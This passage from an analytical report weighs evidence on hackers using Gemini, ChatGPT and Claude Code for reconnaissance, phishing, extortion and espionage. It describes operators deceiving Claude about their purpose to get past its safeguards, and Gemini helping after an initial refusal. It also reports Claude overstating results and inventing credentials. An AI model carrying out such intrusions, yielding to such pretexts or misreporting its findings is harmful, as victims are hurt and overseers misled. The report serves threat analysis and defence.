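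UNC6418 searched for particular email addresses and credentials, and shortly afterwards Google saw it send phishing messages to all of those accounts. The campaign concentrated on Ukraine and the defence sector. A match that complete is unlikely to be a coincidence. Google did not say how many accounts there were, whether Gemini had supplied the addresses, or whether anyone fell for the messages. Finding an address is only a small part of preparing a tailored attack. Google had not attributed UNC6418 to any government, so its best evidence linking a search to an attack is not a confirmed case of state use.

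The link between Gemini use and attacks is weaker for Temp.HEX. The group used Gemini and other AI tools to gather details about specific people, including some in Pakistan. Google saw no attack on those people as a result, though the group soon included similar Pakistani targets in a campaign. A group interested in Pakistan would probably research and attack Pakistanis even without a chatbot, so the overlap is little evidence of what Gemini contributed.

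APT42's use comes closest to the tailoring that researchers have tested in experiments. Its operators gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the person to respond. They also looked for official email addresses and researched possible business partners to make an approach believable. In this case Google described only the requests and traced no particular message from Gemini to a recipient. The group very likely used some of this work, since Google had reported in November that APT42 often impersonated people from think tanks and other reputable organisations.

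APT42's use of Gemini was also less automated than the tool that Heiding and colleagues tested, which did its own research. At APT42, a person had already chosen the target and found the biography. Using Gemini this way saves some labour per target, but somebody still has to start work on each one.

UNC2970 has long posed as corporate recruiters to approach people in the defence industry. It used Gemini to look up large defence and cybersecurity companies, particular technical jobs and what those jobs paid. This was probably meant to make its fake recruiters more convincing, since they would know the usual salary. A real recruiter would ask the same questions, and Google acknowledged that the activity blurs the line between professional research and reconnaissance. Classifying it as reconnaissance therefore depends on Google having correctly identified the people behind the account.

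Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) makes that case more believable. It describes North Korean groups using AI to study job advertisements and learn which skills and tools an invented person should mention. Three of the groups it names, Coral Sleet, Sapphire Sleet and Jasper Sleet, often approach victims with interviews or financial opportunities. Two companies with separate data saw much the same preparation, but each has its own names for hacking groups, so it is hard to tell how many different groups they saw.

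### Building trust before sending the link

Ordinary phishing usually puts the link or request in the first message, but in rapport-building phishing the attacker starts with something harmless, answers the replies, and sends the malicious link or file only after gaining the target's trust. The early messages contain nothing malicious for a filter to detect, and when the link arrives, it seems to come from an acquaintance.

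The method takes a lot of work, because someone must keep up every conversation, sometimes for weeks and in a foreign language. This makes it even less scalable, in Herley's sense, than ordinary spear phishing. A model that could hold these conversations unaided would save far more labour than one that only writes the opening message.

Google wrote in February 2026 that attackers use models to keep up believable exchanges over several messages. Its two examples, APT42 and UNC2970, show groups using models for research, personas and translation, which support a conversation but stop short of carrying it on. A case from November is slightly stronger evidence. UNC1069, a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, had Gemini write excuses and requests to reschedule meetings in Spanish, which are useful in an ongoing correspondence. Google did not report whether the group sent them.

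The evidence is better for UTA0388, a China-aligned group. The security company Volexity detected its campaigns against organisations in North America, Asia and Europe between June and August 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*, the group posed as researchers from invented institutions, at first sending simple links and later holding long conversations with targets before sending a malicious file.

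Volexity assessed with "medium confidence" that software had sometimes written and sent the messages with almost no human supervision, according to The Hacker News' *From HealthKick to GOVERSHELL* (2025). The assessment left open whether the automation involved a language model. Volexity pointed to invented details and a general lack of coherence in the emails. These flaws are reasonable evidence of carelessness, but a person hurriedly pasting text from a chatbot could have produced them too.

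OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with UTA0388's. The email address used to register at least one of them had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The users asked for changes to tone and regional wording, so people were working on at least some of the texts, although they left implausible contact details in the signatures.

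The same users looked into automating the choice of targets with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The system would analyse web pages, build a list of recipients and generate something likely to interest each of them. This is very close to the mass tailoring that worries researchers. OpenAI could not tell whether the group went ahead. If it did, the work happened on another company's model or on the group's own machines.

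### What OpenAI and Microsoft found in 2025

OpenAI's wider findings agree with Google's January 2025 conclusion. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, June 2025) described ten operations, four of them probably of Chinese origin. One, which OpenAI named "VAGue Focus", used ChatGPT to translate messages from Chinese into English. The messages looked like social engineering, and their senders claimed to work for two media outlets and a consultancy. The operators described these organisations as fronts for gathering intelligence.

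Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks, including scams and influence campaigns as well as hackers. Its October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), concludes that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods rather than designing new operations around it. OpenAI found no case in which its models had given hackers a new offensive capability.

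The October edition describes a group of accounts used to draft phishing messages in Korean, often about cryptocurrency. Their activity overlapped with a spear-phishing campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had described. OpenAI could not independently confirm that the users were North Korean, and it found no evidence that its models had produced the campaign's malware.

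Microsoft (2025) used bolder language in its annual *Digital Defense Report*, published in October. Its introduction describes autonomous malware and AI agents that can already adapt their tactics while operating. But its overview of AI-assisted attacks lists kinds of use, such as automated spear phishing and reconnaissance, without examining cases that would show how often they happen.

The most widely reported figure from Microsoft measures influence campaigns, not intrusions or phishing. AP's *Microsoft* (2025), a news story about the company's report, says Microsoft identified more than 200 instances in July 2025 of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content, over twice as many as a year earlier. The story presents this figure alongside a rise in cyberattacks on the United States, but Microsoft's chart counts AI-made content that state-linked groups posted on media platforms.

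Microsoft was more restrained five months later, writing in March 2026 that people still decided whom to attack and when to deploy their tools. It had not seen attackers use agents on a large scale, which it attributed to unreliability and operational risk. It called malware that queries AI models "experimental and uneven". The one substantial exception it reported was Coral Sleet, which had used agentic tools throughout the preparation of its lures, from building fake company websites to setting up servers and testing malware.

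### What one provider can see

In February 2026 Google said it had not yet seen state-backed groups achieve capabilities that would fundamentally change the threat. It saw growing interest in agents but no evidence that attackers were using them in real operations. APT31, a group based in China, came fairly close to technical reconnaissance when it had Gemini analyse weaknesses and draw up test plans for specific American targets. Google didn't report that this led to a break-in.

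This statement described what one company could observe at the end of 2025, and it dates quickly. A later edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* is subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy".

Low Russian activity on Gemini did not mean that Russian hackers were ignoring AI. In January 2025 Google found only three Russian groups using Gemini, mostly for harmless purposes. It suggested that the others might be avoiding Western platforms, using Russian tools, running models on their own computers or preferring another Western model. Five months later the Russian group APT28 was using a Chinese model in malware against Ukraine.

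Chinese groups also have domestic alternatives to Gemini. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes a China-aligned group, Earth Krahang, that installed an AI coding tool from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, on the server it used to run its attacks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers may use different models for different parts of their work. One provider may then see only a harmless-looking translation request, while another sees a request for a list of names.

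Google's view of its own product is incomplete too. Its January 2025 analysis started from groups it already tracked, so it would miss unknown groups and known groups that kept their accounts well separated from their attacks. Careless groups are easier to catch. For example, TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian group, asked Gemini for help with a program that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, and Google used this information to disrupt the group's campaign. More disciplined groups are probably underrepresented in the published cases.

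Outsiders cannot check most of these attributions because the companies do not publish the account data behind them. Russia, China and Iran deny using cyber operations for espionage, as AP notes. Their denials are weak evidence against detailed technical findings, but the companies have their own interests. Google sells both security services and Gemini, so it benefits when customers take the threat seriously and when its model's safeguards look effective. In January 2025 Google stressed that those safeguards had worked. By November it had found a China-linked group that got help from Gemini after an initial refusal.

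The largest gap in Google's February assessment was an espionage campaign that Anthropic had described publicly three months earlier. A state-backed group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to carry out much of the intrusion. Google could truthfully report that it had seen no such use of agents, because the attackers' prompts to Claude would not have appeared in Gemini's records.

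## Two intrusions run through Claude Code in 2025

Anthropic published its account of that campaign in November 2025. Three months earlier, it had described a criminal who used the same product, Claude Code, to steal data and blackmail the data's owners. Claude Code works on the user's computer, where it can write programs, run them and react to the results. Programmers use it to build and repair software, and the same abilities let it operate hacking tools.

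These two cases are much stronger evidence than anything in Gemini's records that an agent can do the work of a real intrusion, though nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic. The company described no phishing in either case, so the reconnaissance mostly targeted computer systems rather than people. Persuasion appears only in the criminal case, where the model wrote ransom notes after the break-in.

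### Extortion with an agent's help

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the criminal case, which the company labels GTG-2002. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

It is unclear how many of the 17 organisations the criminal broke into. Anthropic's full report calls them "potentially" affected, the shorter Anthropic (2025) post calls them "targeted", and OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* describes them all as hacked. Anthropic lists data stolen from a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution, so at least some of the break-ins succeeded.

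The criminal chose victims mainly by how easy they were to enter. Claude Code scanned thousands of the gateways that let employees connect to an office network remotely, picked out vulnerable ones, and sorted the results by country and type of technology. Anthropic calls this targeting opportunistic. The attack is scalable in Herley's sense because scanning another thousand gateways takes very little extra work, but criminals could run scans like this long before language models existed.

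Claude probably made more difference after the break-in, when each new victim normally takes up a person's time. It found the important servers, extracted login credentials and helped the criminal reach more machines. It also wrote malware and reworked it when the first attempts to avoid detection failed. The criminal had given it standing instructions that misrepresented the purpose of the work and identified the most important targets.

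Claude then went through the stolen files, which included patient records, bank details, social security numbers and export-controlled documents. It pulled out thousands of individual records and organised them by how the criminal could make money from them. One person would need a long time to work out which files from 17 unrelated organisations would embarrass or endanger their owners.

### Ransom notes written from the victim's own files

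Ransomware gangs usually encrypt a victim's files and charge for unlocking them. This criminal threatened to publish the data instead. Claude studied each victim's finances to suggest how much to demand, and the demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. (Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic says that some exceeded $500,000.)

Claude also wrote the notes, in which it cited the victim's financial figures and number of employees and made threats based on the regulations in the victim's industry. For each victim, it drew up other ways to profit, such as selling the data or blackmailing people who appeared in it.

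A ransom note persuades by threat, so phishing experiments reveal little about how well it works. The reader already knows the sender is a criminal and has to decide whether the threat is credible and whether paying is worth it. But tailoring a ransom note should be easier than tailoring a phishing email. A tool that researches strangers on the web is limited to public information and sometimes finds the wrong person, while a model reading a company's accounts has private and mostly accurate facts.

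GTG-2002 shows that at least one criminal tried something very close to the searches of victims' files that Carlini and colleagues had predicted. We don't know if it was profitable, because Anthropic didn't say whether anyone paid. The economics look favourable, though, partly because banks can't reverse Bitcoin payments. If just one victim paid the lowest demand, the income would average about $4,400 for each of the 17 organisations, which is surely far more than the model cost to run.

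Outsiders cannot judge how persuasive the notes were. The examples Anthropic published are simulations that its staff wrote after studying files from the operation.

### How much the criminal directed

Anthropic has described the division of labour between people and Claude in this case in two different ways. In August it wrote that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take. OODA Loop reported that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November Anthropic compared the case with a more autonomous one and wrote that in the earlier case people were "very much still in the loop, directing the operations".

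The November description fits the details better. In August Anthropic also wrote that Claude gave guidance "in real-time" during the break-ins, which implies that someone was there to receive it. Most likely, a person directed each step and left many of the choices within it to Claude, such as which records to extract or how large a ransom to suggest.

Speaking of sophisticated attackers, Klein also said that one individual could now do what had required a team. Anthropic describes this criminal as sophisticated too, so the case shows a capable person getting more done. It is little evidence that a beginner could have run the same operation.

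### The espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the second operation, which it labels GTG-1002, in mid-September 2025. It spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations. On 13 November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, some at major technology companies and government agencies. It did not name the victims or say exactly how many there were. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by describing at least 30 breaches, which confuses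 the targets with the victims.

If a handful means five, about one attempt in six succeeded. The agent clearly let the group attempt many intrusions at once, but we can't tell whether it made success more or less likely, because there is no comparable figure for the same group working by hand against the same organisations.

The operators built scaffolding that gave tasks to multiple instances of Claude Code, collected the results and tracked each intrusion. They also misrepresented their purpose to Claude, which Anthropic calls "social engineering". Anthropic describes no other social engineering in the campaign.

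### Who decided and who acted

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What people did | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | picked the organisations and started the work | very little |
| Reconnaissance | gave general direction | mapped the targets' systems and looked for weaknesses |
| Finding vulnerabilities | approved the move to active exploitation | found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits |
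| Credentials and lateral movement | reviewed stolen credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems | collected credentials and worked out what each one opened |
| Collecting data | approved what to take in the end | searched databases, extracted data and ranked it by intelligence value |
| Documentation | used the records to plan further work | recorded findings, credentials and progress throughout |

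Reconnaissance was the activity that most exceeded what Google had reported. Claude worked on several targets at once and kept separate records for each. In one successful intrusion, it mapped the internal network and identified the databases and other valuable systems without anyone telling it where to look. Against other targets, it catalogued hundreds of services. APT42's operators, by comparison, had to give Gemini a person's biography and ask how to approach them.

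Anthropic considered data collection the most autonomous phase. At one technology company, Claude queried databases, identified proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. The documentation let one operator take over from another or resume after a break of several days. Anthropic saw signs that the group later passed its access to other teams, which suggests people continued some of the intrusions after Claude's part ended.

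In the two examples for which Anthropic published a breakdown, people controlled how far the intrusion went, but Claude took many harmful steps before consulting them. In one, Claude found a flaw, wrote an exploit and tested that it worked before a person approved using it. In the database example, Claude logged in, created a way back into the system and downloaded the results before a person reviewed them.

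### What "80 to 90%" measures

The most widely repeated claim about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic has worded this claim in several ways. Its full report gives the figure as a share of "all tactical work", which excludes strategic choices such as whom to attack. Its shorter summary, under the same title, gives it as a share of "the campaign". SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) changed it to a share of the "intrusion lifecycle".

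Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave a fourth version. He testified under oath to two House subcommittees on 17 December 2025, and the transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). In his written statement, he said that Claude automated about 80 to 90% of the campaign's tasks, and that people directed Claude and reviewed its output in the rest.

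Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of activity, the number of requests and patterns of use, but did not publish a count. The two worked examples allow a rough check of the estimate.

| Example | Claude's time | People's time | Steps by Claude | Steps by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 14 | 2 |
| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 9 | 2 |

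Claude's share of the time is between 95% and 97%, higher than the headline figure, if we pair the low ends of the ranges with each other and do the same for the high ends. Claude did 14 of the 16 steps in the first example (88%) and 9 of the 11 in the second (82%), both within the published range. This favours Graham's wording, in which the figure is a share of tasks. The match could still be a coincidence, because anyone writing such a list can split one task into three or merge three into one.

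A share of tasks is weak evidence of who made the important decisions, because "map the network" and "approve the break-in" each count as one task. According to Anthropic, people intervened at perhaps four to six critical points per hacking campaign. If each decision took as long as in the two examples, one intrusion needed between eight minutes and two hours of a person's attention. For comparison, researching one person and writing one email by hand took 34 minutes in the phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues.

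Graham and Klein both estimated that the system let one operator do the work of about ten people. This is roughly what the percentage implies. If a model takes over a share *a* of the work and a person does the rest at the old pace, each person's output rises by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − a)

For a = 0.8 that factor is 5, and for a = 0.9 it is 10, so the ten-person estimate matches the top of Anthropic's range. Both figures come from the same company, so the estimate is not separate evidence. The formula also ignores the time people spend checking the model's mistakes.

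These figures also exclude the work of building the scaffolding. Lawfare reports that Klein told CyberScoop this was the "hardest part of this entire system" and took a lot of human work. This work is done only once, like the 260 hours that Heiding and colleagues allowed for building a phishing tool, so it matters less with each additional target, but it still affects who could copy the operation.

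### Speed, and a correction

Anthropic argued that the pace of the attack "proves" that Claude was working autonomously. At its peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second. The online summary originally said "thousands of requests per second", and Anthropic corrected it on 14 November, the day after publication. The lower rate was still too fast for anyone to have typed each request.

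But speed is weak evidence of how much the model decided for itself. Thirty sessions each making one request every ten seconds would together make three per second, and a conventional program following fixed rules can be faster still. Anthropic's more convincing argument is that Claude took in large amounts of data and wrote comparatively little text, as one would expect if it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

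### Ordinary tools and false results

The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that security professionals use to test their own networks, such as network scanners and password crackers. The code it wrote itself mostly connected these tools to Claude. Graham confirmed that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont took this as a reason for calm. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* quotes his comment that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here", and adds that defenders already know how to deal with these tools. Lawfare answers that open-source tools are exactly what one would expect. Both are right. A single familiar attack is no harder to stop than before, but defenders who have left known weaknesses open will suffer if such attacks become easy enough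 to try on everyone.

Anthropic wrote that less experienced and less resourced groups could now potentially carry out attacks of this kind, but neither of its cases shows this. It described the spies as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and said they had to build a demanding system first. In December, Graham made the narrower claim that current models can help "dedicated, sophisticated groups".

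Claude also frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as secret. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because people had to check every result carefully.

That is hard to reconcile with reviews lasting two to ten minutes, because checking whether a claimed break-in happened will often take longer. Anthropic may have picked examples that went smoothly, or the operators may have checked less than they should have. Either way, the published times are probably a poor guide to the average case.

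*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) suggests that these errors may explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. The group probably lost some time and some chances because of them, but well-defended targets would also produce a low success rate. Trying invented credentials on a real system also leaves failed logins for defenders to notice, which matters more to spies than to criminals.

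### No indicators for outsiders to check

Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, also raised the objection that other specialists made most often, which was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an intrusion, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or the digital fingerprints of their files. Reports on intrusions usually include them so that other organisations can search their own records for the same traces and find out whether they were victims too.

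Beaumont made the same complaint, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. So did a consultant who goes by Kostas T and an offensive security specialist called djnn, both quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. djnn pointed out that Anthropic had not named the tools, described the stolen information or explained how a defender could recognise an AI agent in a network. djnn concluded that the paper "smells like bullshit". The Stack contrasted the paper with Volexity's report on UTA0388 a month earlier, which did include indicators.

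Graham addressed part of this in his testimony, saying that Anthropic had collected technical indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI companies. It had also notified the affected organisations. This may have protected the people most at risk, and publishing the indicators would have shown the attackers what Anthropic knew. But other organisations still could not check whether the group had attacked them, and independent researchers could not test Anthropic's account.

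The missing indicators are a good reason to be unsure of the details, but a weaker reason to think the campaign did not happen. If Anthropic had invented the campaign, it would have had to mislead the authorities as well as the public, and an executive would have had to repeat the story to Congress under oath.

Congress did not investigate the case independently. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cited Anthropic's own report for the facts in its letter asking the company to testify. Some members of Congress also went further than Anthropic's account. At the hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen said that such attacks could now run with "little to no human interaction", although Anthropic had described people approving each major escalation. Representative Seth Magaziner called it an attack "against our country". Anthropic has not said how many of the targets were American, and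 Graham's written statement refers to "foreign governments and global companies".

### The evidence against China

Graham attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party on three grounds. The first was technical evidence from the network the operators used to hide their location. The second was that the targets matched the party's known interests. The third was that the operators kept Chinese working hours, took lunch breaks and observed national holidays.

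The hidden network could be the best evidence, but Anthropic has not published what it found there. The choice of targets is weaker evidence, because many governments want to spy on technology companies and other governments. Working hours point to a time zone, which China shares with several other countries, and a careful group could fake them. The holidays would be more specific, but China had no public holiday in September 2025, so that observation probably comes from activity before or after the few weeks of attacks Anthropic described.

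China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence and that the government opposes hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. A denial would be expected whether or not the attribution was correct. The claim about missing evidence is accurate only in that Anthropic kept its evidence private.

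The pseudonymous researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need an American model if China was doing so well in AI. Graham said they probably chose Claude for its ability to write code and work as an agent. Hackers do not have to favor their own country's tools, and the users connected with UTA0388 had worked with both ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

### Anthropic's interest in the story

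Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Senator Chris Murphy that he was being played by "people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that try to shape regulation for their own benefit. He accused Anthropic of frightening the public so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. According to heise online, the security researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt".

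Anthropic had something to gain. The report presents Claude as able to do the work of experienced hackers and recommends that security teams use AI for defence. Graham used the case to argue for limits on China's access to advanced chips, a policy that would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. The Stack gives an earlier reason for distrust. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, said that a Claude model had found a complex vulnerability with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have made up both the vulnerability and the fix.

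LeCun's explanation fits the policy requests less well. Graham mainly recommended government testing of models, sharing threat information, better tools for defenders and chip controls, none of which is a ban on open models. LeCun also had an interest of his own, since Meta had released many open models.

The case was also embarrassing for Anthropic, which had to admit that spies used its product to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic took up to two weeks after the first confirmed attack to notice, and Magaziner asked Graham why it had taken so long. Commercial interest is a good explanation for the emphasis on "firsts" and for phrases such as "unprecedented", but it doesn't explain why Anthropic disclosed failures that critics then used against it.

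### Could ordinary automation have done the same?

Some specialists accepted that the campaign took place but questioned how much Claude had contributed. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, called the campaign "a hybrid model" in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. She thought existing software and scripts could have achieved similar savings. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many of the details were plausible but the account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the individual attacks "trivial" and considered AI's orchestration of them the important development.

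Mitrokotsa's objection concerns how much Claude added beyond conventional tools. Anthropic's evidence cannot settle this, because nobody ran the same campaign with conventional tools for comparison. A script could certainly have done much of the scanning and tested stolen passwords. It would have been far less able to interpret an unfamiliar company's database and pick out what a foreign intelligence service would want, or to write an exploit for a flaw it had just found. Claude's advantage over older automation was therefore probably largest in the middle and later phases.

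Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get results from models that nobody else could. He asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. This misreads the figure, which is Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic gave no figure for how often Claude obeyed or succeeded. A model could do 90% of the work in a campaign that mostly failed, which is close to what Anthropic described.

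Other sceptics said in November 2025 that agents could not yet carry out tasks with many steps without human help. A month later, Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter and Mozilla, testified at the same hearing as Graham and cited a new Stanford study that weakened this objection. In the study, an autonomous agent searched a live network for vulnerabilities and outperformed nine of ten human participants, and 82% of its findings were valid. The study does not show what happened in GTG-1002, but it makes Anthropic's account of Claude's abilities much easier to believe, including its report that Claude regularly produced false results.

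Later reports of real attacks suggest the same, although they also come from Anthropic. Anthropic found in its study of 832 banned accounts that orchestration now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further cyber operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

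## A 2026 espionage operation with automated phishing

One of those later cases includes phishing, which Anthropic's two 2025 cases lacked. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, used Claude to build lists of targets, set up phishing websites, send the emails and check who had fallen for them. APT42 and UTA0388 had used AI for parts of this work, or looked into doing so. GTG-20006 combined these steps in one operation and stole email from at least eight organisations.

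By the end of 2026, Google and the security company Palo Alto Networks had also found agents carrying out real break-ins, for criminals as well as spies. Nearly all of the agents' work was searching and attacking computer systems. Published cases of agents persuading people are much rarer, and even in the GTG-20006 operation it is unclear how much of the persuading Claude did.

### The division of labour

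Claude gathered public information and examined the email and remote access systems of possible targets, which gave the group its phishing lists. Other automated workflows chose and registered web addresses, set up their servers, sent the emails and monitored for successful break-ins. The group also had agents check whether security products detected its malware and alter it when they did.

The human operator mainly stepped in to revise Claude Code skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of task. Anthropic says that across the cyber cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Once the group was inside a network, the operator directed Claude as it ran commands, collected credentials and moved between machines.

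This reduced the human labour per target more than APT42's use of Gemini did, because GTG-20006's operator worked on the procedure rather than on each target. Most of the labour did not depend on the number of emails, and each further email needed very little. In Herley's terms, that is much closer to a scalable attack.

Anthropic did not disclose several facts that would show how far the automation went, including how many emails the group sent, how many people received them and how closely each one was tailored. It also did not say that Claude wrote the messages. Claude probably did, since writing is the part of phishing that models have done well for longest, and it would be odd to automate everything except the writing. The published account gives no sign that Claude answered people who wrote back, so this case does not show automated rapport-building.

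The group's main way in was device code phishing, which abuses a legitimate sign-in method for devices that can't show an ordinary login screen. The victim enters a code on a genuine Microsoft page and unknowingly lets the attacker into the account. The victim has no fake login page to notice, and a second proof of identity helps less than it does against ordinary phishing because the victim completes the sign-in personally.

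### Ministries, drone makers and hotel guests

Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with others in the Middle East, North Africa and Asia. The count covers the group's planning and reconnaissance as well as live operations, so some of these organisations may never have received an email. The count is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in the same account that the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. It must either be a cautious minimum or exclude some organisations that the group only scanned.

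The eight organisations that lost mail included a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body. Eight out of 20 can't be read as a 40% success rate for the attacks, because both numbers are minimums and neither measures how many individuals resisted. Stolen mail is still far better evidence of harm than a click in an experiment.

The group repeatedly sought information about military drones. It exported mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built and found details of an unannounced product. It also took over WhatsApp accounts to copy conversations, and its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

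The largest reported theft of personal data in the operation relied on stolen credentials, not phishing. The group used them to get into a North African government technology authority, where it took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies.

The group also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It redirected guests' internet traffic to its own servers, where it tried to get the guests to install malware. It then combined the hotels' guest records with data from the guests' devices to decide whom to pursue, looking especially for Ukrainian officials and people who make drones.

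Hotel records are more useful for this than anything on the open web because they show who is staying in which room. Anthropic does not say whether Claude or a person matched the guests to the group's interests.

### What Microsoft could confirm

Microsoft (2026) described the hotel attacks under the name CaptiveCrunch on 31 July, before Anthropic published its account. It attributed them to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Anthropic says only that its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard.

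Anthropic and Microsoft are almost certainly describing the same attackers. Anthropic cites Microsoft's report as an account of the same hotel method. Both companies also describe attackers who used device code phishing against Microsoft 365 accounts and then registered their own devices. One malware name on Anthropic's list, CloudSyncSvc, closely resembles "Cloud Sync Service", the label Microsoft found the group's malware hiding under.

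Microsoft gives weaker evidence about the group's use of AI. It says the group used AI "to support a significant portion of these operations", but not which portion or how it measured this. Its one concrete example is a credential-stealing program whose tidy, thorough comments suggest that a model might have helped write it. Microsoft also thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so its statement about AI may rest partly on Anthropic's records. Microsoft's account is good evidence that the espionage happened, but it gives only weak support to the claim that agents ran it.

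Microsoft's description of the group's control panel also suggests that people did a lot of work after a computer was infected. The panel supported separate accounts for several operators, who could browse a victim's files, take screenshots and type commands. The group would have had little use for such a panel if it expected Claude to handle everything.

The security company ReliaQuest reported the hotel attacks eight days before Microsoft did. *Hackers Hijack Hotel Wi-Fi to Steal Microsoft 365 Credentials* (Paganini, 2026) summarises ReliaQuest's findings, which cover conference centres as well as hotels. These findings are the most independent evidence for the hotel attacks, but they add no information about what agents did. Anthropic was more open about this operation than about GTG-1002, this time publishing indicators of compromise.

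Nobody has published figures for the group's output before and after it began using AI, so it is hard to say how much it gained. Microsoft traces device code phishing by Midnight Blizzard to August 2024 and does not consider the latest version fundamentally new, so the SVR had the method, and presumably the staff, before it had these workflows. AI probably let the group replace its websites and malware faster and pursue more targets at once.

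### Two undergraduates and fifty targets

A second espionage case mainly shows who can now run such an operation. Anthropic describes GTG-10007 as a group of Chinese speakers, probably living in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering.

The group targeted roughly 50 organisations. Its agents ran reconnaissance continuously. They listed a target's internet-facing systems, checked them for known weaknesses and used the results to choose what to examine next. A lead agent could divide the work among many others running at the same time, and some of the work went on while the owners were away. Saved records let the group resume a campaign where it had stopped.

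A separate set of 13 agents collected open-source intelligence on a schedule, downloading public material such as American military contract notices and social media content. Another program summarised the results and scored them in the style of an intelligence report. Most of this research concerned institutions and policy, and Anthropic does not link it to messages sent to anyone.

Far fewer than 50 organisations are known to have lost anything. Anthropic describes three cases: an education technology company that lost students' personal data, a retailer whose live systems the group could alter, and a Southeast Asian government agency from which the group took citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses. Anthropic also says the group did hands-on work only against victims in China. If that is right, the agents must have retrieved the Southeast Asian agency's records largely by themselves.

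Anthropic concludes from its cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The students support this less than one might expect, because they weren't beginners. They were part of a team, and one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. A better example is a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, think tanks and media for a month and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. But the activist had also built custom scanning software, so the safest conclusion is that AI lets one capable person do what used to take several.

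### Criminals who steal credentials in bulk

The criminals in the same report were less selective about their victims. Anthropic found Claude being used by several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys that developers had left there by mistake. Most of that person's confirmed breaches began with credentials found in this search or in a second search for developers' keys.

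Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of that work. In a different break-in, a criminal went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

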